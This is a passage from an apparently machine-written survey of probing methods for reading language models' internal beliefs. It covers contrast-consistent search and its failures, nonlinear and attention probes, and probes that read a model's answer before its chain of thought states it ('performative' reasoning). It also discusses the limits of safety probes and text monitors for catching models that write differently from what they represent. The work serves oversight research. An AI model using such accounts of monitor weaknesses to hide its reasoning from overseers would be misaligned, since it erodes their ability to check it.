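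Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved two theorems that make the problem look worse. Questions can be sorted into two groups by any rule, such as whether they contain an odd number of letters. A probe that outputs 1 and 0 for pairs in one group, and 0 and 1 for pairs in the other, has a CCS loss of exactly zero, the same as a perfect truth probe.

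The second theorem covers imperfect probes. If a probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2 for a pair, and we subtract each output from 1, we get 0.1 and 0.8. This reverses the probe's answer to the question, but the consistency loss is still 0.01. The confidence loss also stays the same once Farquhar and colleagues correct a bias towards low outputs in the original formula. By reversing selected pairs, we could make any probe give whatever answers we like without changing its loss.

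The theorems don't show that a linear probe could compute these functions or that training would find them. A linear probe probably can't detect whether the number of letters is odd, so the restriction to linear probes rules out some wrong functions that the consistency loss was supposed to rule out. A more flexible probe could learn more wrong functions.

### Bananas and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which features CCS finds in practice. In one experiment, they gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, pairs of texts containing the same film review, one claiming that the review was positive and the other that it was negative. Both texts in a pair ended with the same word, chosen at random from "Banana" and "Shed". To use this word, a probe had to detect combinations, such as "positive" with "Shed" or "negative" with "Banana", because detecting the word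 alone would give both texts the same output and wouldn't reduce the loss. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, learned these combinations and sorted the pairs by word with 100% accuracy, while their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance.

Next, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the random words with the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted what Alice thought of the film. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the prompt explained that everyone copies Alice's answers and ended with "I think it is", so agreeing with Alice was arguably the right way to continue. They add that the probes may only have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice.

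A third experiment avoids both problems. In the prompt, Alice sorted texts by topic correctly, except for texts about companies, which she mislabeled on purpose because she dislikes capitalism. The final text came without her opinion. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would give, while they did well on other topics. The simpler PCA method mostly gave the correct answers, although the activations also formed clusters that matched Alice's opinion.

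Burns argued in 2022 that only a few features in a model would behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. They didn't count them, so the question remains open. Even if there are only a few, researchers would still need a way to tell which one represents the model's own knowledge.

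### Models trained to give wrong answers

A fairer test of CCS needs a model that represents the correct answer internally but reliably writes something else. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models, starting from eight base models, to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentions Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 23 + 45 = 68 and accepts 23 + 45 = 78.

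Mallen and colleagues trained probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with Bob in the prompt. A probe that had learned Bob's answers had an average AUROC of 0.53 for the truth, and one that had learned correct answers from Alice's prompts had 0.87. CCS recovered 54% of this gap, for an AUROC of about 0.71. A logistic probe trained on the same contrast pairs with labels recovered 75%.

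CCS did have one advantage here, because its probes rarely switched to Bob's answers. Performance on the easy questions also predicted performance on Bob's hard ones better for CCS probes than for supervised probes. This is some evidence against the worry that CCS will just track what a model is about to write.

CCS is attractive mainly because researchers can train it on questions they can't answer. But when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the questions, easy and hard, with both characters, it recovered only 15% of the gap, even though they used the correct answers to decide which end of the direction meant "true". It was also sensitive to wording. On Mistral 7B, CCS trained on Alice's easy questions recovered 67% of the gap when all questions followed one template, and none of it when they followed a mixture of templates. The supervised probe on contrast pairs fell only from 87%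 to 83%.

### Progress since 2025

Researchers now understand CCS better, but they haven't found a way to make it single out a model's beliefs. Schouten and Bloem removed each part of the loss in turn on five data sets where CCS works. Accuracy was still 81% to 100% with only the confidence loss, but 60% to 70% with only the consistency loss, which was the original reason for the method.

They explain this by the size of the scores. Along a direction where activations barely vary, every output is close to 0.5, so every pair adds up to about 1 whether or not the direction means anything. The confidence loss steers the probe towards directions with more variation. Schouten and Bloem replace both losses with a calculation that finds, among directions $v$ of length 1, the one that minimises

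$$\sum_i (v\cdot x_i^+)(v\cdot x_i^-)$$

where $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the normalised activations of pair $i$. A pair with scores of 3 and −3 contributes −9, while a pair with 0.1 and −0.1 contributes only −0.01, so large opposite scores count most. The calculation has an exact solution and no longer depends on random starting weights. It is about as accurate as CCS.

It also ranks the other directions, which can reveal that a data set contains more than one candidate. On COPA, a set of questions about plausible causes and effects, two directions stood out. The top one appeared to track whether an answer described something pleasant, such as gracious guests, or unpleasant, such as hungry guests. The second predicted the correct answer 70% of the time. Schouten and Bloem had to inspect examples and labels to tell which was which.

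In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), distracting features still misled every prompting and probing method studied, including CCS. Combining several predictors helped only partly. Such failures could go unnoticed, since people would use these methods where they have no labels to check the results. CCS is still used as a baseline, for instance in *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false model outputs. The benchmark uses labels to decide whether a high CCS score indicates a true or false output. New label-free methods also continue to appear, most recently in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026).

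Consistency has been more successful as a training signal for models' outputs. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a search for labels that don't contradict each other and that the model can predict from one another. The paper reports that an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, trained with this method and no human labels, performed about as well as a version trained with human supervision. The search fails when the concept isn't already salient to the model, as with a preference for poems about the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes that such methods work because favouring labels that are jointly likely under the pretrained model guards against overfitting. But this could also favour popular misconceptions, and a method that relies on a model's predictions about text can't show whether the model believes something different from what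 it writes.

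## Nonlinear probes and the risk that the probe does the work

Better training data can fix a linear probe that fails on negated statements because it was trained only on affirmative ones. But activations can also form a pattern that no linear probe can classify correctly, whatever its training data. For example, suppose the first number in an activation is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones, and the second is 1 if the sentence pairs a city with its own country and −1 if it doesn't.

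| Statement | True? | Activation | Product of the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan. | no | (1, −1) | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | yes | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Paris is not in France. | no | (−1, 1) | −1 |

A linear probe's scores for the two true statements are $w_1 + w_2 + b$ and $-w_1 - w_2 + b$. Both have to be above zero, so their sum, $2b$, does too. Its scores for the two false statements, $w_1 - w_2 + b$ and $-w_1 + w_2 + b$, have to be below zero, but their sum is also $2b$. No value of $b$ satisfies both conditions, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four statements right. A probe that multiplies the two numbers gets all four. A neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's could learn to do the same if its training data included negations.

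It is less clear whether the model in this example represents truth. Its activations record whether the sentence contains "not" and whether Paris and France belong together. Those two facts determine whether the statement is true, but the two still have to be combined. If the model never combines them, the truth value exists only in the probe's output.

The table is what Bürger and colleagues' formula gives if we remove the general truth direction and add a direction for polarity. Real models may come close to this arrangement in their early layers. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the general direction was still much weaker than the one that reverses under negation. A nonlinear probe at that layer might classify negations correctly by doing a step that the model itself only completes some layers later.

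This is a reason to try a linear probe on every layer before trying a richer probe on one of them. If the truth value affects what the model writes, some later layer has to combine the two numbers. The model's last step is also linear, because its score for each possible next token is, apart from some rescaling, a weighted sum of the numbers in the final activation. So a model that correctly answers "true" or "false" must separate the two cases along a direction in that activation. But that late, it is hard to distinguish what the model takes to be true from what it is about to write.

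### The linear representation hypothesis

Many researchers expect linear probes to be enough because of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues found two new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) suggests one reason the hypothesis might be true. Each neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick up information stored along a direction in a single step.

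Early evidence that models represent concepts as directions came from word embeddings, lists of numbers that each stand for a single word. Subtracting "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if gender were a direction. But one well-known set of embeddings solved 75% of the analogies on an early test and fewer than 30% on a larger one. In language models, researchers have since found directions for the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. When researchers amplified it to ten times its usual maximum, the model generated text identifying itself as the bridge.

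The hypothesis also has counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, and several models represent the numbers they add along a spiral. An older kind of network recorded a token's position in rings, like the layers of an onion. These cases refute the strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, but not the weak form, that some features are. It is hard to imagine a finding that would refute the weak form.

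A linear probe can sometimes detect a feature that isn't a single direction. If the seven days of the week lie on a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so a linear probe can recognise Tuesday. Within that plane, it can't separate Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday from the other three days. A straight line also can't separate an inner ring from the one around it.

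The most worrying result for belief probes may be that, in GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found linear representations for relations whose two sides often occur together in text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. A linear probe might therefore work on well-known facts and miss obscure ones that the model has also learned. Theory doesn't settle whether this happens. Lee and colleagues point out that the best-known proofs of linearity cover only the last layer, whereas truth probes often work best in the middle layers.

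### Probing a model that plays Othello

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs flip to that player's colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played, such as "E3", without the board or the rules. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. In a separate run, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and left out every game that began with it. The error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model can't simply have memorised games.

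They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than their error rate of about 27% on an untrained model. A two-layer neural network was wrong on only 1.7% of squares.

A nonlinear probe was still wrong on about 26% of squares when applied to an untrained model, even though that model's activations also preserve some information about the moves. It did much better than a linear probe on the trained model but hardly any better on the untrained one. This suggests that the probe wasn't simply working out the board from the moves, and Li and colleagues reasonably concluded that the trained model had learned a nonlinear representation of the board.

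Nanda and colleagues showed that the need for a nonlinear probe came from the labels. Linear probes became almost perfect when they labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it was, instead of black or white.

The four Paris statements show why the labels mattered so much. Suppose the first number in an activation is 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, and the second is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Black discs then lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). These are the positions of the true and false statements in the table, so a linear probe can't read off the colour, but multiplying the two numbers gives it. Li and colleagues were right that the model tracks the board, but their probe had probably learned to convert "mine" and "yours" into colours, a step the model didn't need.

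Both groups also checked that the model uses what their probes found. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until their nonlinear probe decoded a different board. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations. Both groups then counted the illegal moves the model predicted and the legal moves it missed, given the altered board. The average was 2.72 errors without intervention, 0.12 with the nonlinear method and 0.10 with the linear one.

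From about the middle of a game, however, the model often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board, which suggests that it also uses shortcuts that don't depend on the full board. Changing the model's internal representation of the board still changed its moves late in the game. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the work to seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reports more evidence that they learn the board.

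Nanda and colleagues take the change of labels as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a model of physics with a neuron that holds the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly and squared distance linearly. Squared distance may be the more natural description, since the law of gravity uses it.

Something similar could be happening with truth. A model trained on text might keep track of whether a statement fits its speaker and, separately, whether the speaker is reliable. Truth would then depend on the two together, just as a disc's colour depends on both whether it is "mine" and whether it is Black's turn, so linear probes for truth would work on encyclopedias but fail on statements by liars. This is speculation, but if it were right, a richer probe would score better without showing us what the model keeps track of, whereas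 better labels would show us.

### How much a probe can learn by itself

The check with an untrained model is useful, but it doesn't measure how much a probe could memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags for each word. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to represent these tags, so a probe can only learn them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

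| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy on the real tags, but it could have learned almost any other tags. Shrinking it to ten hidden neurons barely reduced its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, a popular way to constrain neural networks by switching off random inputs during training, did not reliably help.

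Linear probes can memorise too, as the 71.2% shows. A linear probe that reads 4,096 numbers can fit any labels on up to 4,097 statements, barring coincidences in where their activations lie. Many sets of true and false statements are about that size or smaller, so a truth probe's accuracy on its training data means very little.

Adapting control tasks to truth takes some thought. If every statement got its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new statements, and all probes would score about 50% on the control. The random labels have to depend on something that recurs, such as the city a statement mentions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to probes that predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Success depended partly on how far along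 the reasoning the activation came from, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. In the layers the paper concentrates on, all 50 probes still beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as the standard baseline, but the probe isn't always the cause of low selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the model for the label instead of attaching a classifier. It reached 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective method, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. A model's activations may make words easy to identify, which alone makes random tags easier to learn. Hewitt and Liang found that the same linear probe was more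 selective on ELMo's second layer than on its first, and they suspected that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

High selectivity can also mislead, because control tasks detect memorisation, and a probe can compute part of the answer itself without memorising anything. A probe that could only multiply the two numbers in the Paris example would be useless at memorising random labels, so its selectivity would be excellent, but it would still be doing the last step of the reasoning.

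### Measuring effort instead of accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort it takes to get from activations to labels. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender uses a probe's predictions to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.07 bits when $p = 0.95$.

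The receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the message length must account for the probe as well. One way is to add the number of bits needed to describe the probe's weights. In the other, online coding, the sender transmits a small batch of labels uncompressed, and both sides train the same probe on it. The sender uses that probe to compress the next batch, then both sides retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process.

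Suppose there are 1,000 statements, half of them true. Without a probe, encoding the labels takes 1,000 bits. If a probe assigns 95% probability to each correct label after seeing 100 examples, the total is about 167 bits: 100 for those examples and about 67 for the rest. If another probe learns nothing useful until it has seen 800 examples but then does equally well, the total is about 815 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the regularity behind the labels is much easier to find in the first case.

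On Hewitt and Liang's task, a neural network with two hidden layers was right on 97.5% of the real tags and 91.9% of the random ones, so the two look fairly similar by accuracy. With the method that counts the bits needed to describe the weights, the real tags took 85 kilobits and the random ones 470. Online coding gave similar results, with 96 and 515 kilobits. These results barely depended on the size of the network, whereas selectivity depends on it heavily.

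Description length is a fairer way to compare a linear probe with a richer one, because the richer probe can score better if its improved fit outweighs its added complexity. But description length doesn't show whether the model or the probe computed the result. A probe that multiplies two numbers follows a very short rule, so it would score well even if the model never multiplied them.

### The case for the most accurate probe

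Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that simpler probes are better. They argue that probing should measure mutual information, which is how much an activation reduces our uncertainty about a label:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Here $T$ is the label, $R$ is the activation, $H(T)$ is our uncertainty about the label in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation. We can't calculate $H(T \mid R)$ directly, but a probe's average cross-entropy loss can never be lower than it. If half the statements are true, $H(T)$ is 1 bit. A probe with a loss of 0.3 bits per label then shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about the label, and a better probe with a loss of 0.1 bits raises this to at least 0.9. A weak probe underestimates the information. On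 this view, there is no difference between the probe learning the task and the activation encoding the answer.

As an argument about information, this is sound, but information is the wrong thing to measure if we are looking for beliefs.

Pimentel and colleagues prove that a model's activations can't contain more information about a label than the sentence does, since the model computes them from the sentence. Given the facts of geography, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" determines its own truth value, and so does any activation from which we could recover the sentence. By this measure, a model trained on no text about Bissau does as well as one that has learned where it is, because the ideal probe would itself contain the geographical facts. Pimentel and colleagues accept that their result casts doubt on probing, and they call for a precise definition of how easy information is to extract.

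They also suggest comparing the activations with a version that has some information removed. For parts of speech, they compared BERT, another older language model, with a baseline that represented each word without its context. BERT gave a higher estimate in only five of eleven languages, so most of what the probes found was available from the words alone.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, apply a similar check to something closer to belief. They had language models play games with hidden information and trained linear probes to predict what the models couldn't see, such as an opponent's strategy. They then trained the same kind of predictor on the raw facts in the prompt. It did nearly as well as the probe only for the opponent's strategy, which is roughly a count of past moves. For the opponent's type and the game's equilibrium (strategies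 that neither player would gain by changing alone), it stayed near chance. A linear probe couldn't have worked these out from the prompt, so the model must have done at least part of the calculation. With a nonlinear probe, the same check would need an equally powerful predictor on the raw facts, and if that predictor scored well, it would remain unclear whether the model or the probe had done the calculation.

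### Choosing nonlinear probes by symmetry

When a linear probe isn't enough, there are endless nonlinear ones to choose from, and Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, try to narrow them down. They prove that if two models give identical scores to every possible next token, then under mild conditions the final activations of one must be an affine transformation of the other's, so we can convert between them by taking weighted sums and adding constants. The two sets of activations hold the same information in different coordinates. A family of probes shouldn't succeed on one model and fail on the other, so it should be affine-invariant, meaning that for every probe it contains, it also contains the version converted to the other model's coordinates.

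The Paris example shows how a family can fail this test. Suppose a second model stores the sum and the difference of the two numbers:

$$u = h_1 + h_2, \qquad v = h_1 - h_2$$

The true statements now lie at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the false ones at (0, 2) and (0, −2). Multiplying $u$ by $v$ gives zero for every statement, so a probe that can only multiply different coordinates works on the first model but fails on the second. A probe that can also square coordinates still works on the second, because $h_1h_2 = (u^2 - v^2)/4$.

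Lee and Kondor also require the probes to be shallow, meaning that every probe in the family is a weighted sum of functions from a fixed, finite list. They prove that only polynomials up to some chosen degree then qualify. Linear probes are degree 1, and degree 2 adds squares and products of pairs. The result depends heavily on this second requirement. Small neural networks of a fixed size pass the invariance test, since their first layer can absorb the conversion, but they aren't shallow in this sense because adding two of them together generally gives a bigger network. Someone who defined "shallow" differently could include them.

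When Lee and Kondor hid a pattern like the Paris one in 64 dimensions, linear probes were right 50.1% of the time and degree-2 probes 100%. Real activations are harder because the number of products grows quickly with the activation's size. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has 4,097 adjustable values and a full degree-2 probe has about 8.4 million, so Lee and Kondor also use a compact version that multiplies two weighted sums.

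The compact probe was tested on subject–verb agreement in three small Pythia models. "Dogs" and "run" agree because both are plural, so the probe has to compare two tokens. The compact probe had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96, 17 to 20 points higher than a linear probe. A full degree-2 probe scored between the two because it overfitted.

Lee and Kondor paired subjects with verbs from other sentences to stop the probe from recognising sentences. The model had never processed the two words together, so it had not computed whether they agreed. Its representations encoded whether each word was singular or plural, and the probe compared them. A high score from an affine-invariant probe is therefore no evidence that the model represents the property, so this result is not a clear win for richer probes.

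It doesn't always matter whether the model or the probe does the computation. Lee and Kondor also built a monitor for cases where a model either complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The monitor has to combine the risk of the prompt with whether the model refused, and the compact probe raised the AUROC from 0.906 to 0.976. Someone running such a monitor has no reason to care whether the model or the probe combines the two.

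The symmetry argument is also exact only at the final layer. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that the middle layers, where most truth probes operate, may have other symmetries that would allow other probes.

### When a richer probe changes nothing

A richer probe sometimes leads to the same conclusion as a linear one. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave models written descriptions of someone turning around in a room and asked what the person would see at the end. Linear probes identified the direction and angle of each turn more than 99% of the time in most layers, but did poorly at identifying which way the person was now facing. Small neural networks led to the same conclusions in preliminary tests, so Yang and colleagues kept the linear probes. This makes it less likely that the probes did poorly on orientation just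 because they were linear. In Bao and colleagues' work on truth probes, linear and richer probes also led to the same conclusion in the more capable models.

When a linear probe already classifies easy statements almost perfectly, a richer probe has little room to do better, so we learn little if the two perform equally well. We can learn more from settings where linear probes fail, including deception, and from attention probes, which gain flexibility by choosing among tokens. Extra capacity also can't guarantee success in the worst case. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some properties could be so complex that no efficient probe of any kind would do meaningfully better than guessing.

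Even a linear probe can recover information that the model isn't using at that moment. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, followed a model as it worked through nested expressions such as "(True and False) or (True xor True)", writing out each intermediate result. They used linear probes and also a geometric measure, which requires no training, of how easily the activations separate into true and false. Separation rose sharply just before the model wrote a result, fell afterwards, and rose again when a later step needed that result. The linear probes remained accurate long after the peak. A probe could still retrieve the intermediate result, but the model no longer kept it in the form that it seems to use for computing.

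## Probes that read many tokens at once

Making a probe nonlinear doesn't help if it reads the wrong token, such as a full stop that retains little of the model's judgement. Scoring every token isn't enough either, because most tokens carry little information about the answer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) applied directions fitted at the last token to every token of a text and kept the highest score. This worked worse than reading the last token alone, though directions fitted to all the tokens might have done better. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most while learning how to read them.

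### How an attention probe works

An attention probe has two sets of weights, a query $q$ and a readout $v$. The query gives each token a score, $q \cdot h_i$, where $h_i$ is the activation at token $i$. A function called a softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The probe then applies the readout to the weighted sum of the activations:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{q\cdot h_i}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot h_j}}, \qquad s = v\cdot\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i h_i\Big) + b$$

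Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first is positive if the statement seems true so far, and the second is high where the first is reliable. With a query of (0, 1), a readout of (1, 0) and $b = 0$, the last three tokens of "Paris is the capital of France." might look like this:

| Token | Activation | Query score | Weight | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| of | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0.11 | −1 |
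| France | (3, 2) | 2 | 0.79 | 3 |
| . | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0.11 | −1 |

The probe's score is about 2.15, so its output is "true". With the same readout, a linear probe on the full stop would score −1 and output "false", and a plain average of the three tokens would score only 0.33. If the query starts near zero, as in *ReLope* (2026), the weights start almost equal, so the probe begins close to a plain average and learns to give some tokens more weight than others.

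*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) separates the pooling step, which combines the tokens, from the readout, which is usually linear. An attention probe mainly adds flexibility to the pooling. If the text has only one token, that token's weight is 1 and the probe is an ordinary linear probe. The probe also can't multiply a number at one token by a number at another. Because the weights add up to 1, its score is above zero exactly when

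$$\sum_i e^{q\cdot h_i}\,(v\cdot h_i + b) > 0$$

and this sum has a separate term for each token. Suppose one token recorded only whether a sentence contains "not", and another only whether its city and country belong together. A probe with a single query would still get at most three of the four Paris statements right, for the same reason as a linear probe.

Some versions also have a richer readout. A probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) passes each activation through a small neural network, then uses several queries. The paper credits the single-query design to a 2025 paper by Kantamneni and colleagues.

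When a probe can choose its tokens freely, it may rely on very few of them. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025), softmax pooling often concentrated on a single token. That is fine if the token holds the model's judgement, but it may only be where the text reveals the answer.

### Reading the answer before the model gives it

Many models now write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It can be thousands of tokens long, and nobody knows in advance where in it the answer forms. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from the beginning of its reasoning. The study used four-option multiple-choice questions and two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion).

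The first method was an attention probe, trained on the reasoning up to a random point so that it would work at any stage. The second, forced answering, cut the reasoning short and made the model choose a letter immediately. The third used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to read the reasoning so far and judge whether the first model had settled on an answer. This monitor saw only text and was instructed not to solve the question itself.

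The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad exam-style benchmark that mostly tests recall. On these, the best attention probe for DeepSeek-R1 predicted the final answer with 87.98% accuracy, averaged over positions in the reasoning and then over questions. A linear probe reading one token reached 31.85%, compared with about 28% for guessing.

Boppana and colleagues conclude that no single token reliably holds the answer throughout the reasoning. But tuning may explain part of the gap between the attention and linear probes, because they chose the training settings by trying several on attention probes, then used the same settings for the linear probe. These settings matter a great deal, since an attention probe with a learning rate a hundred times smaller scored only 25.5%.

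An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28.24%. The paper presents this as evidence that the probe reads out the answer rather than working it out. As with other control tasks, this result is informative only if the random labels follow a pattern that a probe could learn.

### Easy and hard questions

On the MMLU questions, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started low and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model goes on writing as if it were undecided although its answer is already readable. They measure this by how much faster the monitor's accuracy rises than that of the other two methods:

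| Model | Questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS | MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS | GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A value near 0 means that the two methods improve at about the same rate, which can happen even if one stays ahead throughout. The contrast between easy and hard questions is large for DeepSeek-R1 and much smaller for GPT-OSS. The result also depends on the monitor's instructions, which were to answer "N/A" when in doubt and not to guess too early. A monitor that guessed more readily might have narrowed the gap on MMLU.

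The probes were trained only on MMLU questions, so they might have done worse on GPQA just because it was unfamiliar. Forced answering needs no training and shows the same pattern, which makes this explanation less likely. Among smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the best probe's accuracy on MMLU fell from 73% with 32 billion parameters to 55% with 1.5 billion. Smaller models probably have to work out more of the answers as they write.

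Two examples show the difference. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in B stayed above 90%. On a question about Python 3, the probe first predicted an answer that would have been right in Python 2. Its prediction changed at about the point where the difference between versions came up in the reasoning.

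Changes of mind in the text seem to be partly genuine. In 215 of 522 MMLU transcripts, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Steps that backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation made up 2.0% of steps in these transcripts, compared with 4.5% in the others. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent order between such steps and sudden shifts in the probe's prediction. For DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations tended to follow the shifts on MMLU but not on GPQA, and for GPT-OSS, reconsiderations sometimes came first.

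Stopping the reasoning once the probe's confidence reaches a set threshold can also save computation. For DeepSeek-R1, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The paper's abstract gives different savings, up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, without stating the thresholds.

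### When answers form

Studies that probe one token at a time often find that the answer appears late. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* trained linear probes on Gemma-3 27B to predict the correct answer rather than the model's own. The probes stayed near chance accuracy until about the last 40 tokens of reasoning that averaged 260 tokens. Nonlinear probes did worse. The author suggested that the belief might be spread over many tokens and that a probe with attention might find it.

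Some answers do form late, though. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran nonlinear single-token probes on twelve tasks. In one, the model had to decide whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a sequence. The probe's accuracy was near 50% while the model was still counting and rose above 90% only after the last digit. On easier tasks, the probes found a rough early signal, which Xu and colleagues attribute to pattern matching. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that answers to school mathematics problems build up gradually. It used forced answers from two small Qwen models, so a weak probe can't explain the late appearance there.

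A linear probe on one token can work very well when researchers know which token to read. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) read the last token before the reasoning began, in five models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their difference-in-means probes predicted the final answer with an AUROC of at least 0.988 on spotting anachronisms. On logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helped most, the AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.88. In *Reasoning Theater*, the probes had to work at every point in the reasoning, where the useful token keeps changing, and this may therefore be the main reason for the attention probe's advantage.

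Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made models answer after every sentence of their reasoning and kept only problems where reasoning clearly helped. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. In one model's answers to competition mathematics, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. On average, the boundary came closer to the middle of the reasoning than to the end. Its position depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the problem. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of the tokens, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%.

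To test whether the later sentences matter, Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers on one side of the boundary. The answer stayed the same in 95% of runs when the altered numbers came after the boundary, but in 61% when they came before it. The design of this comparison favours their conclusion, because the prompt still contained the intact earlier part when they altered the later part.

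They also trained attention probes to classify each step as having no guess, a temporary guess or the final guess. These probes read the last token of each recent sentence. On the kind of mathematics problem used in training, they detected the boundary within two sentences in 62% to 98% of cases, depending on the model, and stopping there saved 35% to 55% of the tokens.

### A belief or a planned answer?

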